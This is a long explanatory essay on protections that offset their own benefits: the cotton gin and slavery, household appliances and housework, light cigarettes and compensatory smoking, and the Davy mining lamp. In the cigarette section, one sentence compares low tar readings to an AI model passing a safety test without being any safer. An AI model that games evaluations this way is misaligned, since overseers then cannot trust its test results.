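The price of enslaved people is the clearest sign that demand for labour grew. Olmstead and Rhode (2008) calculate in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* that the real price of a young enslaved man rose by 1.9 per cent a year from 1804, while the price of cotton slowly fell. By 1860 a strong field worker cost about $1,500, and the total value owners placed on enslaved people had risen from $291 million in 1805 to more than $3 billion.

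The claim that slavery was dying out before the gin is harder to judge. Many owners freed people after the American Revolution, and the number of free black people in Virginia more than doubled between 1790 and 1810. But the number of enslaved Americans grew by 28 per cent in the 1790s, when cotton was still a small crop, so slavery was not disappearing by itself in the South.

The cotton boom may still have prevented a gradual emancipation like those in the northern states, because it made freeing enslaved people more expensive for their owners. The free share of the black American population fell from 13.2 per cent in 1820 to 11 per cent in 1860, though this was partly because nearly all southern states made it harder to free anyone after Nat Turner's slave rebellion of 1831.

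### How much the gin explains

American cotton exports rose from less than 140,000 pounds in 1792, the year before Whitney invented the cotton gin, to nearly 18 million in 1800. But AI Impacts found that cotton production was growing about as fast just before 1793 as just after it, which suggests that something besides the gin was driving growth. The production figures begin only in 1790, too late to establish a firm trend.

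The most likely cause is demand from Britain. From 1769 British inventors built machines that spun far more cotton than before, and the mills that used them needed a new supply of fibre. Demand from these mills still mattered long after planters adopted the gin. Engerman and colleagues find that the price of enslaved people rose and fell largely with British demand for American cotton.

Planters also needed land. The Atlantic states grew over 95 per cent of the cotton crop in 1810 and less than a quarter in 1859. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the move west accounts for about half of the growth in cotton output per enslaved worker between 1800 and 1860. Much of this western land belonged to Native nations. In the 1830s the American government expelled at least 60,000 people from the Southeast, and more than 8,000 died on the way west, according to the Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin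 and Its Legacies*. Cotton profits gave the government a strong reason to seize the land, so the gin probably contributed indirectly to the expulsions too.

Once ginning was fast, picking became the main bottleneck. Olmstead and Rhode collected about 700,000 daily records of how much cotton individual workers picked on 142 plantations. The average amount a worker picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the increase to new varieties of cotton, bred from seed that the planter Walter Burling brought from Mexico in 1806. The new plants were easier to pick and gave more fibre.

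The historian Edward Baptist argues instead in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014) that picking rates rose because overseers set ever higher quotas and whipped people who missed them. Violence was part of the system, and quotas may have risen as better plants let people pick more. But the regional pattern fits the seed explanation well. In 1840 workers in the newer western states, where breeders had developed the best varieties, picked about 111 pounds a day, compared with 61 in the older states.

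The new seeds saved labour in picking cotton, much as the gin had saved labour in cleaning it. Planters again responded by growing more, since faster picking let them plant more cotton for each worker. Between the crops of 1839 and 1859, output per worker rose by 79 per cent, yet the number of enslaved farm workers in the cotton counties also rose, from 960,000 to 1.46 million.

The 1859 crop came to about 5.4 million bales of 400 pounds. By a rough calculation, cleaning it without saw gins would have taken about 290,000 people working 300 days a year with foot gins, at 16 days a bale. That is a fifth of the enslaved farm workers in the cotton counties. With churkas, it would have taken 1.4 million people, nearly all of those workers.

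Planters could therefore have grown a large crop with foot gins, if these worked nearly as well on Upland cotton, but ginning would have been expensive. Inventors would also have had good reason to improve the roller gin. In 1840 Fones McCarthy built one that cleaned 150 to 200 pounds a day, which would have cut the number of ginners needed to 50,000 or fewer.

The saw gin's effect can't be separated exactly from that of the other causes, because each strengthened the others. Saw gins probably account for much of the speed at which cotton spread in the early years, and for a smaller part of the sixtyfold growth by 1860. They explain little of the growth in the enslaved population, but more of its forced movement west. Whitney's own contribution was smaller still, since others were already improving gins and Holmes's design soon replaced his.

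Even so, more people probably worked as slaves in cotton fields than would have done without the saw gin.

### Household appliances

Manufacturers sold washing machines, vacuum cleaners and electric irons as ways to spare women work, so they pass the test of intent. The machines also saved much time on each task. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) describes a 1940s trial in which a farmer's wife took about four hours to wash a load of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with an electric machine. An electric iron cut her ironing time from four and a half hours to one and three quarters.

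Total hours did not fall in the same way. In *Time Spent in Housework* (1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek compared surveys in which American women recorded how they spent their days. Women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in 1924 and 55 in the 1960s. The time they spent on laundry had risen, which Vanek attributed to families owning more clothes and washing them more often.

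Higher standards are probably only part of the explanation. By the farm test's figures, a family would have to wash and iron three and a half times as many loads before total time rose. Many families in the 1920s had also sent their washing to a laundry or paid a woman to do it, and the electric machine brought this work back into the home.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan makes a broader version of this argument in *More Work for Mother* (1983). New household technology often replaced work done by people other than the housewife. Stoves that burned less fuel saved men from chopping wood, piped water saved children from carrying it, and washing machines replaced laundresses. Cooking, cleaning and child care remained, and these were mostly the housewife's jobs. She could now achieve on her own a standard of living that had once required several people's work, and her family came to expect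 it.

The appliances may still have saved housewives a lot of time. Servants were becoming scarce, partly because women could find better jobs in factories and offices. Without machines, many housewives would have had to do the servants' work by hand, and their hours might have risen well above 55.

Full-time housewives' hours are also a poor guide to all women's hours, because fewer women were full-time housewives by the end of the century. *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey, 2009) linked early time diaries to modern surveys to cover the whole population. Its measure includes cooking, cleaning, shopping, managing the household and caring for family members (NBER, *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century*, 2008).

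Women aged 18 to 64 did about 18 fewer hours of this work a week in 2005 than in 1900. Their hours had fallen by only six by 1965, although most American homes had refrigerators and washing machines by then. They fell by another twelve between 1965 and 2005, as women moved into paid work. This timing suggests that appliances alone did not cut women's hours much, although they may have made it easier for women to take jobs.

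Men did about 13 hours more housework a week in 2005 than in 1900, which offset most of the fall in women's hours. Ramey finds that time spent on housework, averaged over the whole population, rose slightly during the century. Part of that rise occurred because children, who do little housework, made up a smaller share of Americans in 2005.

Household appliances are a weak case for backfire. Total housework stayed about the same, while homes became cleaner and meals more varied. Women, who had done nearly all the housework in 1900, did much less.

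### AI tools and working time

The best early evidence on AI tools shows that they save a small amount of time. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment with about 7,000 office workers at 66 firms. Randomly selected workers received an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the last three months, those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week and did less work outside normal hours. There was no detectable change in the amount or kind of work people did. But the firms gave the assistant to individuals instead of whole teams, and had little time to reorganise or take on more business, so the experiment could not show the growth in output that drives the bottleneck mechanism.

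## Filtered cigarettes, compensatory smoking and delayed quitting

In the early 1950s several studies linked cigarettes to lung cancer, and researchers produced tumours in mice by painting them with tobacco tar. Many smokers quit. Cigarette makers responded by adding filters, and later by selling brands as "light" or "low tar". The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), a review usually called Monograph 13, reports that the average tar reading of American cigarettes fell by more than 60 per cent over the next half-century.

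Smokers can offset lower tar in two ways. Some draw more smoke from each cigarette to get their usual nicotine, which researchers call compensatory smoking. Others keep smoking when they would otherwise have quit, because lower-tar cigarettes seem safer. A driver may speed up because a car feels safe, but compensatory smoking doesn't depend on beliefs about danger, since a smoker who is short of nicotine will puff harder regardless.

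### How the machine measured tar

A cigarette filter is a plug of fine plastic fibres that traps some of the particles in smoke. Tar is everything in those particles except water and nicotine. The main innovation behind low-tar brands was ventilation. Manufacturers pierce the filter with one or more rings of tiny holes, usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end, so that each puff draws in fresh air along with the smoke. Across 32 American brands, this air made up between 0 and 83 per cent of a puff.

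The official tar reading came from a smoking machine. It took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. Tobacco industry researchers had chosen these settings in 1936, more or less arbitrarily, to compare the cigarettes of their day. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices American advertising, adopted the method in the 1960s, and companies printed the results in their advertisements. They usually sold brands measuring up to about 5 milligrams as "ultra-light", and those measuring up to 15 as "light".

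Across 32 studies, smokers on average took 43-millilitre puffs and waited 34 seconds between them, so they drew roughly twice as much per minute as the smoking machine did. They could also cover the ventilation holes with their lips or fingers, while the machine left the holes open.

Manufacturers had other ways to lower the machine's reading without doing much for smokers. A longer paper band around the filter made the machine stop sooner, leaving tobacco under the band that a person could still smoke. Faster-burning paper reduced the number of puffs the machine took. The tobacco itself hardly changed. Cigarettes with a nicotine reading of only 0.1 milligrams contained about 9 to 11 milligrams, much the same as ordinary American cigarettes. A brand could therefore get a low reading without exposing smokers to less tar, much as an AI model may pass a safety test without being any safer.

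### How smokers make up the dose

Nicotine reaches the brain so quickly that smokers can adjust their dose from one puff to the next, and experiments show that they do. Smokers took in less nicotine from their cigarettes when researchers also gave it to them through a drip or a skin patch. They took in more when researchers made the smokers' urine more acidic, which removes nicotine from the body faster.

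The easiest way to make up for ventilation is to take a bigger puff. If air makes up a share d of each puff, the puff must be 1/(1 − d) times as large to contain the same amount of smoke. This is the break-even rule again, and the required puff size rises just as steeply when d is high.

| Brand | Air in each puff | Puff that matches 35 ml of undiluted smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 13% | 40 ml |
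| Marlboro Lights | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Lights 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

A 45-millilitre puff is barely larger than average, so a Marlboro Lights smoker can compensate fully without noticing. Ventilation helps them do so by making the smoke less harsh and the cigarette easier to draw on. Hardly anyone could take puffs of 206 millilitres, so Carlton smokers have to puff more often or cover the ventilation holes to compensate.

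Covering the ventilation holes makes a large difference in heavily ventilated brands. The tar reading of one low-tar cigarette rose from 4.4 to 7.0 milligrams when researchers blocked half the holes, and to 12.6 milligrams when they taped over all of them. Blocking the holes on Marlboro Lights, however, did not change the amount of carbon monoxide in smokers' breath.

Researchers disagree about how many smokers cover the holes. The psychologist Lynn Kozlowski and his colleagues examined tar stains on the filters of 135 discarded ultra-light butts and found signs of covering on 58 per cent. Tobacco industry scientists tested 900 British butts for saliva and found that lips had reached the holes on only 15 per cent, but that figure is probably too low because the test misses fingers and dry lips. The dispute matters mainly for the few smokers who choose the very lowest-tar brands. Smokers of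 the popular light brands can compensate without covering the holes, by taking larger and more frequent puffs.

### Measured intake against machine readings

To find out how much nicotine people absorb, researchers measure cotinine, a substance that the body makes from nicotine and that stays in the blood much longer. They can then calculate how far a smoker has compensated after changing brands:

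compensation = 1 − log(new intake ÷ old intake) ÷ log(new reading ÷ old reading)

The result is 0 if intake falls in line with the machine reading and 1 if intake stays the same. In one experiment, Zacny and Stitzer (1988) moved ten smokers from cigarettes with a nicotine reading of 1.0 milligrams to cigarettes with a reading of 0.4. After five days their cotinine was 25 per cent lower, although the machine reading was 60 per cent lower. By the formula, they had compensated by 68 per cent. (The National Cancer Institute gives 58 per cent, which does not match its own formula.)

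People seem to compensate more fully over longer periods. Frost and colleagues (1995) asked 434 smokers to change to brands with about half the yield and followed them for six months. Cotinine fell by 11 per cent in those who changed at once and by 6 per cent in those who changed gradually. Frost and colleagues estimated compensation at 79 per cent for nicotine and 65 per cent for carbon monoxide.

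Such experiments may underestimate compensation, since participants did not choose to switch and may have disliked the new brand. Lynch and Benowitz (1987) measured cotinine in 197 smokers twice, six years apart. By the second measurement, 62 of them had chosen to switch to weaker brands, with nicotine readings 38 per cent lower on average. They absorbed as much nicotine from each cigarette as before, and their total intake fell by about 20 per cent only because they smoked fewer cigarettes. The National Cancer Institute concludes that people who choose to switch compensate completely, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one small study and a second with similar results. It also doesn't explain why the switchers smoked less; they may have been trying to cut down anyway, or the weaker brand may have helped.

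Surveys of the general population provide much larger samples. Jarvis and colleagues (2001) measured cotinine in the saliva of 2,031 smokers from the 1998 Health Survey for England and estimated how much nicotine they absorbed from each cigarette.

| Average nicotine reading of the brand | Nicotine absorbed per cigarette |
|---|---|
| 0.14 mg | 1.17 mg |
| 0.57 mg | 1.22 mg |
| 0.91 mg | 1.31 mg |

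The strongest group of cigarettes had a machine reading 6.5 times that of the weakest, but people who smoked them absorbed only 12 per cent more nicotine. Smokers of the very weakest brands may be an exception, since some studies found about 30 per cent less cotinine in these smokers.

Nicotine does not cause most of the disease, so the benefit of a light cigarette depends on tar. In machine tests, low-tar brands produce less tar for each milligram of nicotine, and some researchers hoped this would make them safer even if smokers compensated fully for the lower nicotine. But the ratio of tar to nicotine rises when someone smokes the cigarette harder. In a small experiment, Benowitz and colleagues (1986) tested how strongly smokers' urine caused mutations in bacteria, a rough measure of exposure to tar. Relative to the nicotine they absorbed, smokers of low-tar brands had urine that was no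 less mutagenic than that of other smokers.

Compensation therefore offset most, and perhaps nearly all, of the expected reduction in exposure. It would not usually raise total harm by itself, because a smoker who wants a fixed dose of nicotine has no reason to exceed it. Total harm rises only if the same dose comes with more dangerous smoke or if more people smoke.

### Smokers who might have quit

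Quitting greatly reduces a smoker's risk, so even a short delay in quitting can do more harm than a slightly safer cigarette prevents. Surveys suggest that reassurance could cause such delays. Kozlowski and colleagues (1998) asked American smokers of light and ultra-light brands what they would do if they learned that one light cigarette gave them as much tar as one regular. Roughly three in ten said they would probably quit. People often fail to carry out such intentions, so many fewer would have succeeded.

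*Cessation Among Smokers of "Light" Cigarettes* (Tindle, Rigotti and colleagues, 2006) used a national survey from 2000 of about 12,000 current and former smokers. The 37 per cent who had at some time used light cigarettes to reduce their health risk had 54 per cent lower odds of having quit than the rest.

Suppose that difference came entirely from light cigarettes, and that half of the people who never used them had quit. Odds 54 per cent lower would mean that only 32 per cent of those who had used them quit. Across both groups, about 14 per cent more people would still be smoking than if nobody had used light cigarettes.

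The true effect is probably much smaller. Someone who quit in 1965 had little chance to try light cigarettes, while someone who smoked until 2000 had decades to try them. People who found it hard to quit had more time to switch to light cigarettes, so the association could appear even if these cigarettes had no effect on quitting. This would also explain why the association was strongest among people over 65, many of whom could have quit before light brands became common. Heavily addicted or worried smokers may also have turned to light cigarettes after failing to quit.

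*Switching to "Lighter" Cigarettes and Quitting Smoking* (Tindle, Shiffman and colleagues, 2009) examined a 2003 survey of about 31,000 people. The 38 per cent who had switched to a lighter cigarette had 46 per cent lower odds of quitting. Those who had switched for the flavour, for their health and as a step towards quitting were especially likely to have tried to quit in the past year, but less likely to have succeeded. This suggests that many switchers badly wanted to stop and could not, which does not fit well with the idea that reassurance had removed their wish to quit.

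Following the same people over time avoids part of the problem, since researchers know who switched before they see who quits. Hyland and colleagues (2003) followed American smokers from a large community trial and found that switching to lower-tar cigarettes made no difference to whether they later tried to quit or succeeded.

The evidence that light cigarettes delayed quitting is therefore suggestive but weak. None of these studies can measure the effect on smokers who never switched but worried less because they knew they could switch. They also don't count teenagers who might not have started if every cigarette had been as harsh as those of 1950.

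### Lung cancer and tar

Studies that compare smokers of different brands usually find less lung cancer among those who smoke lower-tar cigarettes. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* combined 14 estimates from nine studies and found that smokers in the highest tar groups had 1.42 times the risk of those in the lowest. Its lead author, the statistician Peter Lee, has long advised tobacco companies, but independent researchers have reported similar differences.

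Harris, Thun and colleagues (2004), in *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer*, found that nearly all of the difference in lung cancer risk was between smokers of unfiltered cigarettes and other smokers. They used an American Cancer Society study that recorded deaths among about 940,000 adults from 1982 to 1988. Men who smoked unfiltered cigarettes with at least 22 milligrams of tar were 44 per cent more likely to die of lung cancer than men who smoked medium-tar filtered ones (15 to 21 milligrams), and for women the figure was 64 per cent. But smokers of low-tar and very low-tar brands had about the same risk as smokers of medium-tar filtered brands.

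These comparisons have two weaknesses that make lower-tar cigarettes look safer than they are. People who choose them tend to care more about their health, so they may be more likely to quit during the study or look after themselves in other ways. Researchers also usually adjust for the number of cigarettes people smoke. Suppose someone switches from 20 strong cigarettes a day to 25 weak ones to get enough nicotine. The adjustment compares this person with people who smoke 25 strong cigarettes a day, whose risk is higher than that of people who smoke 20, so it hides any harm from the five extra cigarettes. The National Cancer Institute found that people who switched during an earlier American Cancer Society study increased the number of cigarettes they smoked.

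Trends over time suggest the opposite. *50-Year Trends in Smoking-Related Mortality in the United States* (Thun, Carter and colleagues, 2013) covers three periods. The table shows how many times as likely smokers were to die of lung cancer in each period as people who had never smoked.

| Period | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–65 | 12.2 | 2.7 |
| 1982–88 | 23.8 | 12.7 |
| 2000–10 | 25.0 | 25.7 |

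Smoking became more dangerous relative to not smoking while tar readings were falling. Most of the rise in relative risk among women probably came from longer and heavier smoking, because few of the older women in the first study had smoked since their teens. Longer smoking also explains some of the rise among men. The National Cancer Institute reports that the risk of lung cancer rose between the first two periods even after adjusting for years of smoking and cigarettes per day, though these adjustments are rough.

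Some national evidence favours lower tar. *Declining lung cancer mortality of young Australian women despite increased smoking* attributes a fall in deaths to weaker cigarettes. But lung cancer is rare at that age, so the study had few deaths to analyse, and national averages cannot show whether the women who smoked weaker cigarettes were the ones who benefited.

### A change in the kind of cancer

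Filters and ventilation may have changed where in the lungs cancer develops. Squamous cell carcinoma usually starts in the large central airways, while adenocarcinoma more often starts in the small outer ones. According to *Post-puff respiration measures on smokers of different tar yield cigarettes*, the ratio of squamous cell carcinoma to adenocarcinoma in the United States fell from about 18:1 in 1950 to 1.3:1 by 1995.

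*Diagnosing Lung Cancer* describes how cigarette design could have caused the shift toward adenocarcinoma. Smokers of weak cigarettes take deeper puffs, and filters let through mainly small particles, which travel further into the lungs. The smoke also came to contain more nitrosamines, chemicals that cause adenocarcinoma in animals. Quitting may explain part of the shift, because the risk of adenocarcinoma falls more slowly after people quit than the risk of other lung cancers, so its share of cases grows as more people quit.

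The US Surgeon General's report *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) concluded that changes in cigarettes since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, but found only suggestive evidence that ventilated filters and nitrosamines had played a role. *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and Its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma* (Song, Benowitz and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of chemistry, smoking behaviour and disease, and went further, concluding that ventilation had probably contributed to the rise in adenocarcinoma. It had no experiment or long-term study that separated the effect of ventilation from that of other changes in cigarettes, so its conclusion seems plausible but unproven.

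More adenocarcinoma does not necessarily mean more lung cancer. *Filter cigarette smoking and lung cancer risk* compared 356 Japanese male smokers who had lung cancer with 162 who did not. Those who had only ever smoked filtered cigarettes had a lower risk of both adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, with the larger reduction in squamous cell carcinoma. Among men under 54, however, filter-only smokers had a higher risk of adenocarcinoma. Adenocarcinoma made up 52.4 per cent of new lung cancers worldwide in 2022, according to *Conditional dependence of the "male–SCC, female–ADC" teaching heuristic in lung cancer*, but many of these patients had never smoked.

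The break-even rule helps to distinguish the effect of filters from that of low tar. If filters caused the whole difference that Harris and colleagues found among men, they cut lung cancer deaths per smoker by about 31 per cent. Total lung cancer deaths would then have risen only if filters increased smoking by at least 44 per cent. That seems a large increase, but lung cancer causes only a minority of the deaths from smoking, and filters may have reduced deaths from other diseases by less. Switching from a medium-tar to a low-tar filtered cigarette brought no clear benefit, so even a slight increase in smoking would have made light brands harmful overall.

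Low-tar cigarettes did not noticeably reduce disease, and they probably helped change which type of lung cancer is most common. Whether they increased total deaths depends mainly on how many people kept smoking because of them, which nobody has measured well.

### What the companies knew

Many officials sincerely believed that low-tar cigarettes were less harmful. *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* quotes a 1966 review in which the US Public Health Service judged that lower tar and nicotine would probably make smoking less harmful. This was reasonable at the time, because tar caused tumours in mice and few people outside the industry understood how smokers would respond.

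The National Cancer Institute had access to internal documents, made public through lawsuits, which show that tobacco companies understood compensatory smoking. In 1961 a Philip Morris scientist, Hugh Wakeham, wrote about smokers' efforts to keep up their nicotine intake. In 1975 the company's measurements showed that people who smoked Marlboro Lights got as much tar and nicotine as those who smoked regular Marlboros. A 1984 British American Tobacco document proposed cigarettes that would let smokers take in much more than the testing machine did: "Irrespective of the ethics involved, we should develop alternative designs".

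Brown & Williamson's Barclay brand took this furthest. Plastic channels in its filter fed air to the mouth end, where lips could easily squash or cover them. The machine measured 1 milligram of tar, but smokers could get far more. Rival manufacturers complained to the Federal Trade Commission, and a court agreed that the standard test did not work for this filter.

The companies also studied ways to remove particular poisons from smoke, such as treating tobacco with palladium, but they marketed no product with scientific evidence that it was less harmful. The National Cancer Institute suggests this was partly because a company that denied that smoking caused disease could hardly advertise a cigarette as causing less disease.

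At least one early filter was itself dangerous. In 1952 the Lorillard company launched Kent cigarettes with a "Micronite" filter and promised "the greatest health protection in cigarette history". Until 1956 the filter contained crocidolite, one of the most dangerous kinds of asbestos. Longo, Rigler and Slade (1995) tested cigarettes from surviving packs on a smoking machine and found asbestos fibres in the smoke. They estimated that a pack-a-day smoker would have inhaled more than 131 million long fibres a year. Nobody knows how many smokers this harmed, but it clearly harmed the workers who made the filters. Talcott and colleagues (1989) traced 33 men who had worked in 1953 at a factory that made the filter material. Twenty-eight had died, compared with about eight expected at normal death rates.

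In 1999 the US government sued the main cigarette companies for fraud, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* holds them liable on two counts, racketeering and conspiracy. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, Kessler found that the companies had falsely promoted light cigarettes as less harmful to keep people smoking, and that their own records showed that smokers switched to these brands instead of quitting. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that the government failed to prove another charge, that the companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

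Light cigarettes pass the test of intent in that their makers said they would reduce harm, and officials hoped they would. The ruling is good evidence of what the companies knew and wanted, but weaker evidence of how many smokers they kept from quitting, because a company can overestimate how well its advertising works.

### Bans on "light" labels

The European Union banned terms such as "light" and "mild" from cigarette packs in 2003. Kessler ordered American companies to stop using such terms from January 2007, according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*, but an appeal delayed the order. Congress then passed its own ban, which took effect in 2010. By 2005, cigarettes with 15 milligrams of tar or less made up over 80 per cent of American sales.

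The bans removed the words but left the cigarettes on sale. In the United States, Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, and other brands also switched to colour names. Connolly and Alpert (2014) found that 92 per cent of American smokers could easily identify their usual brand a year after the ban. Sales of the former light brands did not fall.

Smokers' beliefs changed a little, at least for a time. Borland and colleagues (2008) surveyed smokers in the United Kingdom before and after its ban on the labels, which came with a public information campaign. After the ban, fewer believed light cigarettes were safer, but the belief had partly recovered by 2005, when the overall change was no larger than in the United States, which still allowed the labels. Wilson, Weerasekera and colleagues (2009) surveyed 1,376 smokers in New Zealand for *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* and found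 that many still thought light cigarettes were less harmful.

This is not surprising, since smokers can feel that ventilated smoke is cooler and milder, whatever the label, and they reasonably take mildness as a sign of safety.

### Whether to ban filters or ventilation

More than 90 per cent of the cigarettes sold worldwide have filters, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Cigarette Filters*. Recent pressure to ban them comes mostly from concern about litter, because the plastic fibres break down very slowly. A ban was on the agenda when the parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty met in Geneva in November 2025. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Considers Cigarette Filter Ban Ahead of WHO COP11, Sparking Industry Concerns* says that a draft European Union position mentioned a global ban, but that Germany and Italy opposed one within the Union.

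*Pressure is mounting to ban cigarette filters* (Bonini, 2026) reports that ten members of the European Parliament, from the radical left to the centre right, asked for a ban on filters. The European Commission had not decided, but it planned to propose changes to tobacco law by the end of 2026 and to finish reviewing its rules on single-use plastics by July 2027. In November, Brussels, Munich, Dublin and Genoa joined the call for a ban, according to Lavrenteva (2026), summarising a Politico report. Cigarette butts make up about 30 per cent of street litter in Brussels.

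A country would have difficulty banning filters on its own. Leiden University's *European ban on cigarette filters more promising than national measure* (2026) summarises the advice its lawyers gave a Dutch ministry. European law leaves the Netherlands little room for its own ban, and smokers could buy filtered cigarettes across the border or illegally. The lawyers preferred an EU-wide ban and asked for more research on how it would affect health and smoking.

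Supporters expect a filter ban to improve health as well as reduce litter. *Protecting public health and the environment* argues that filters make smoke less irritating and more pleasant, which encourages people to smoke more. Without filters, more smokers might quit and fewer teenagers might start. But if filters reduce the risk of lung cancer, as the comparison with unfiltered brands suggests, those who kept smoking might be worse off. A ban could increase harm per smoker while reducing the number of smokers, so the same break-even test would apply to it as to the filter.

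Banning only the ventilation holes carries less of this risk, because the filter would stay. Smokers would get harsher smoke and lose a false sign of safety. Song and colleagues urged American regulators to consider such a ban. The ban would do little to reduce litter. European regulators would also have to change or drop their tar limit first, because the European Union limits cigarettes to 10 milligrams of tar as measured by machine, and manufacturers have relied on ventilation to meet its limits. The National Cancer Institute reports that Marlboro cigarettes had about twice as much ventilation in the United Kingdom as in the United States.

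## How the miners' safety lamp and flood levees drew people into danger

People who switched to light cigarettes were already smoking, but other protections lead people to work or live in places that had been too dangerous, such as a gassy coal seam or a flood plain. Each person there may be much safer than they would be in the same place without the protection, but many of them would not have gone there without it.

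Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 miners each have a 4 in 1,000 chance of dying in an explosion each year, so four die. A new lamp halves that risk and saves two lives a year. It also lets owners open gassier workings, where the yearly risk would have been 30 in 1,000 by candlelight and is 6 in 1,000 with the lamp. If 500 extra miners go to work there, three of them die each year. Total deaths rise from four to five a year, even though the lamp has made every working safer and the average risk per miner has fallen to about 3.3 in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to a levee that draws people onto a flood plain, and to alignment work that makes an AI model seem safe enough for its developer to release.

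### Firedamp and the gauze lamp

Coal gives off methane, which miners called firedamp. It explodes when it makes up roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the air and meets a flame. According to Galloway's *Annals of Coal Mining*, only about a quarter of the people who died in explosions in the north-east of England burned to death. The blast killed some of the others, and many suffocated in the gases it left behind.

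On 25 May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. Newspaper editors usually avoided reporting such accidents for fear of giving offence, but the local rector, John Hodgson, published a detailed account. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015) describes how the disaster led to a society for preventing mine accidents, which asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help in 1815. Davy designed a safety lamp, and George Stephenson, the engineer at nearby Killingworth colliery, invented a similar one at about the same time.

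Miners in gassy workings then relied on the steel mill, a wheel that threw off sparks as a boy turned it against a flint. Its light was very dim, and the sparks could set off the gas. Smiles writes in *Lives of George and Robert Stephenson* that owners abandoned some of the gassiest pits, and that miners could take no more than a third of the coal by such methods.

Davy found that firedamp needs a high temperature to ignite, and that an explosion will not travel through a narrow enough tube. Metal tubes stopped explosions better than glass ones, which he attributed to metal drawing more heat from the flame. Wire gauze works like many very short metal tubes side by side. Gas can burn inside the lamp, but the wires remove so much heat that the gas outside does not catch fire. Thomas (2015), in *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world*, reports that the coarsest gauze Davy used had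 625 holes to the square inch. The lamp's flame also grew taller in gassy air, which warned miners of the danger.

A draught of six or seven feet per second, about the pace of a brisk walk, is enough to blow the flame against the gauze until the wires are too hot to stop the flame from igniting the gas outside. In 1816 Davy showed mine owners and managers how a jet of gas could make the lamp explode, and advised them to fit a shield. The flame scorched the coat of John Buddle, who managed several of the largest collieries in the north-east. Few people outside the region seem to have heard the warning.

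Damage to the gauze was just as dangerous. At Wallsend colliery in 1818, a boy running with a lit lamp fell and knocked it against a rail. The blow made a hole only big enough for a penknife blade, but the explosion that followed killed four people.

Miners also used the lamp in ways that made it less safe. Tate (1917), in *Further Notes on Safety Lamps*, reports that some worked in firedamp until the gauze glowed red, and that a few collieries employed boys to take away lamps that were too hot to hold. The lamp gave about a quarter as much light as a candle, which tempted people to open it. In 1817 a miner at Harraton colliery unscrewed the gauze because he could not see well enough, causing an explosion that killed 38 men and boys.

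Davy clearly intended the lamp to reduce harm. He refused to patent it and told Buddle that his "sole object was to serve the cause of humanity". Mine managers saw another advantage from the start. In June 1816 Buddle thanked Davy for an invention that would prolong the nation's supply of coal.

### Buddle's testimony and the 1835 committee

Miners in the north-east usually worked a seam in two stages. They first cut a grid of passages, leaving pillars of coal to hold up the roof. Later they came back for the pillars, but the roof broke behind them and released more gas. Before 1816, owners of gassy mines had often left the pillars in the ground. The safety lamp let them remove the pillars, and they reopened old collieries to do so.

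In 1829 a House of Lords committee asked Buddle whether the lamp had made explosions much less common. In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, he replied that he thought it had. But he said the average loss of life had been "nearly about the same" over the past 34 years, and miners had had the lamp for scarcely half of that time. He explained that owners were now working much riskier mines, "which we could not have possibly worked without it".

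Buddle said these mines could not have existed without the lamp. The steel mill was the only alternative to a naked flame, and it was unsafe and so tiring to work that two people had to take turns. He said the lamp had brought in "quite a new era in coal mining", with many new collieries opened and old ones reopened, and that these produced the best coal.

This is valuable evidence because Buddle knew the mines better than almost anyone and was admitting something awkward about a device he admired. However, he gave no figures, and he worked for the owners, who would have preferred to blame the seams rather than their own management. Later writers overstated his claim. Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection* states that Buddle reported a greater loss of life after the lamp was introduced, but the transcript does not support this.

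In 1835, a House of Commons committee counted 447 deaths in the 18 years before the safety lamp and 538 in the 18 years after. Like Buddle, it attributed the rise to gassier seams, and it also cited higher output and larger mines. The London lamp makers Upton and Roberts argued that the Davy lamp itself caused explosions, but they were trying to sell a rival lamp.

The day after the committee began its inquiry, an explosion in the Bensham seam at Wallsend killed 27 men and 75 boys. Buddle called the seam "prodigiously fiery". Miners there could drill a hole in the coal, push in a tin pipe and light the gas that came out. An explosion in the same seam had killed 52 people in 1821, the year after the colliery first reached it.

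Investigators traced the 1835 explosion at Wallsend to two men who were blasting away the roof of a tunnel and had permission to use naked lights. One of them had probably taken his light too close to doors that led to old workings full of gas. No safety lamp had failed. The blast also destroyed a wooden partition that divided the shaft into separate air channels. Buddle thought that at least half the victims might have survived if the partition had held.

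Galloway argues that gunpowder and candles, rather than the lamp, explain why deaths stayed high. Miners in the north-east began blasting coal with gunpowder at about the time Davy invented his lamp. Managers saw little point in shielding the lights where gunpowder could ignite the gas anyway, so miners usually did the first stage of work by candlelight. Even in the north-east, miners used lamps mainly when removing pillars. The worst explosions at Wallsend, Jarrow and Willington began where people were using candles or gunpowder.

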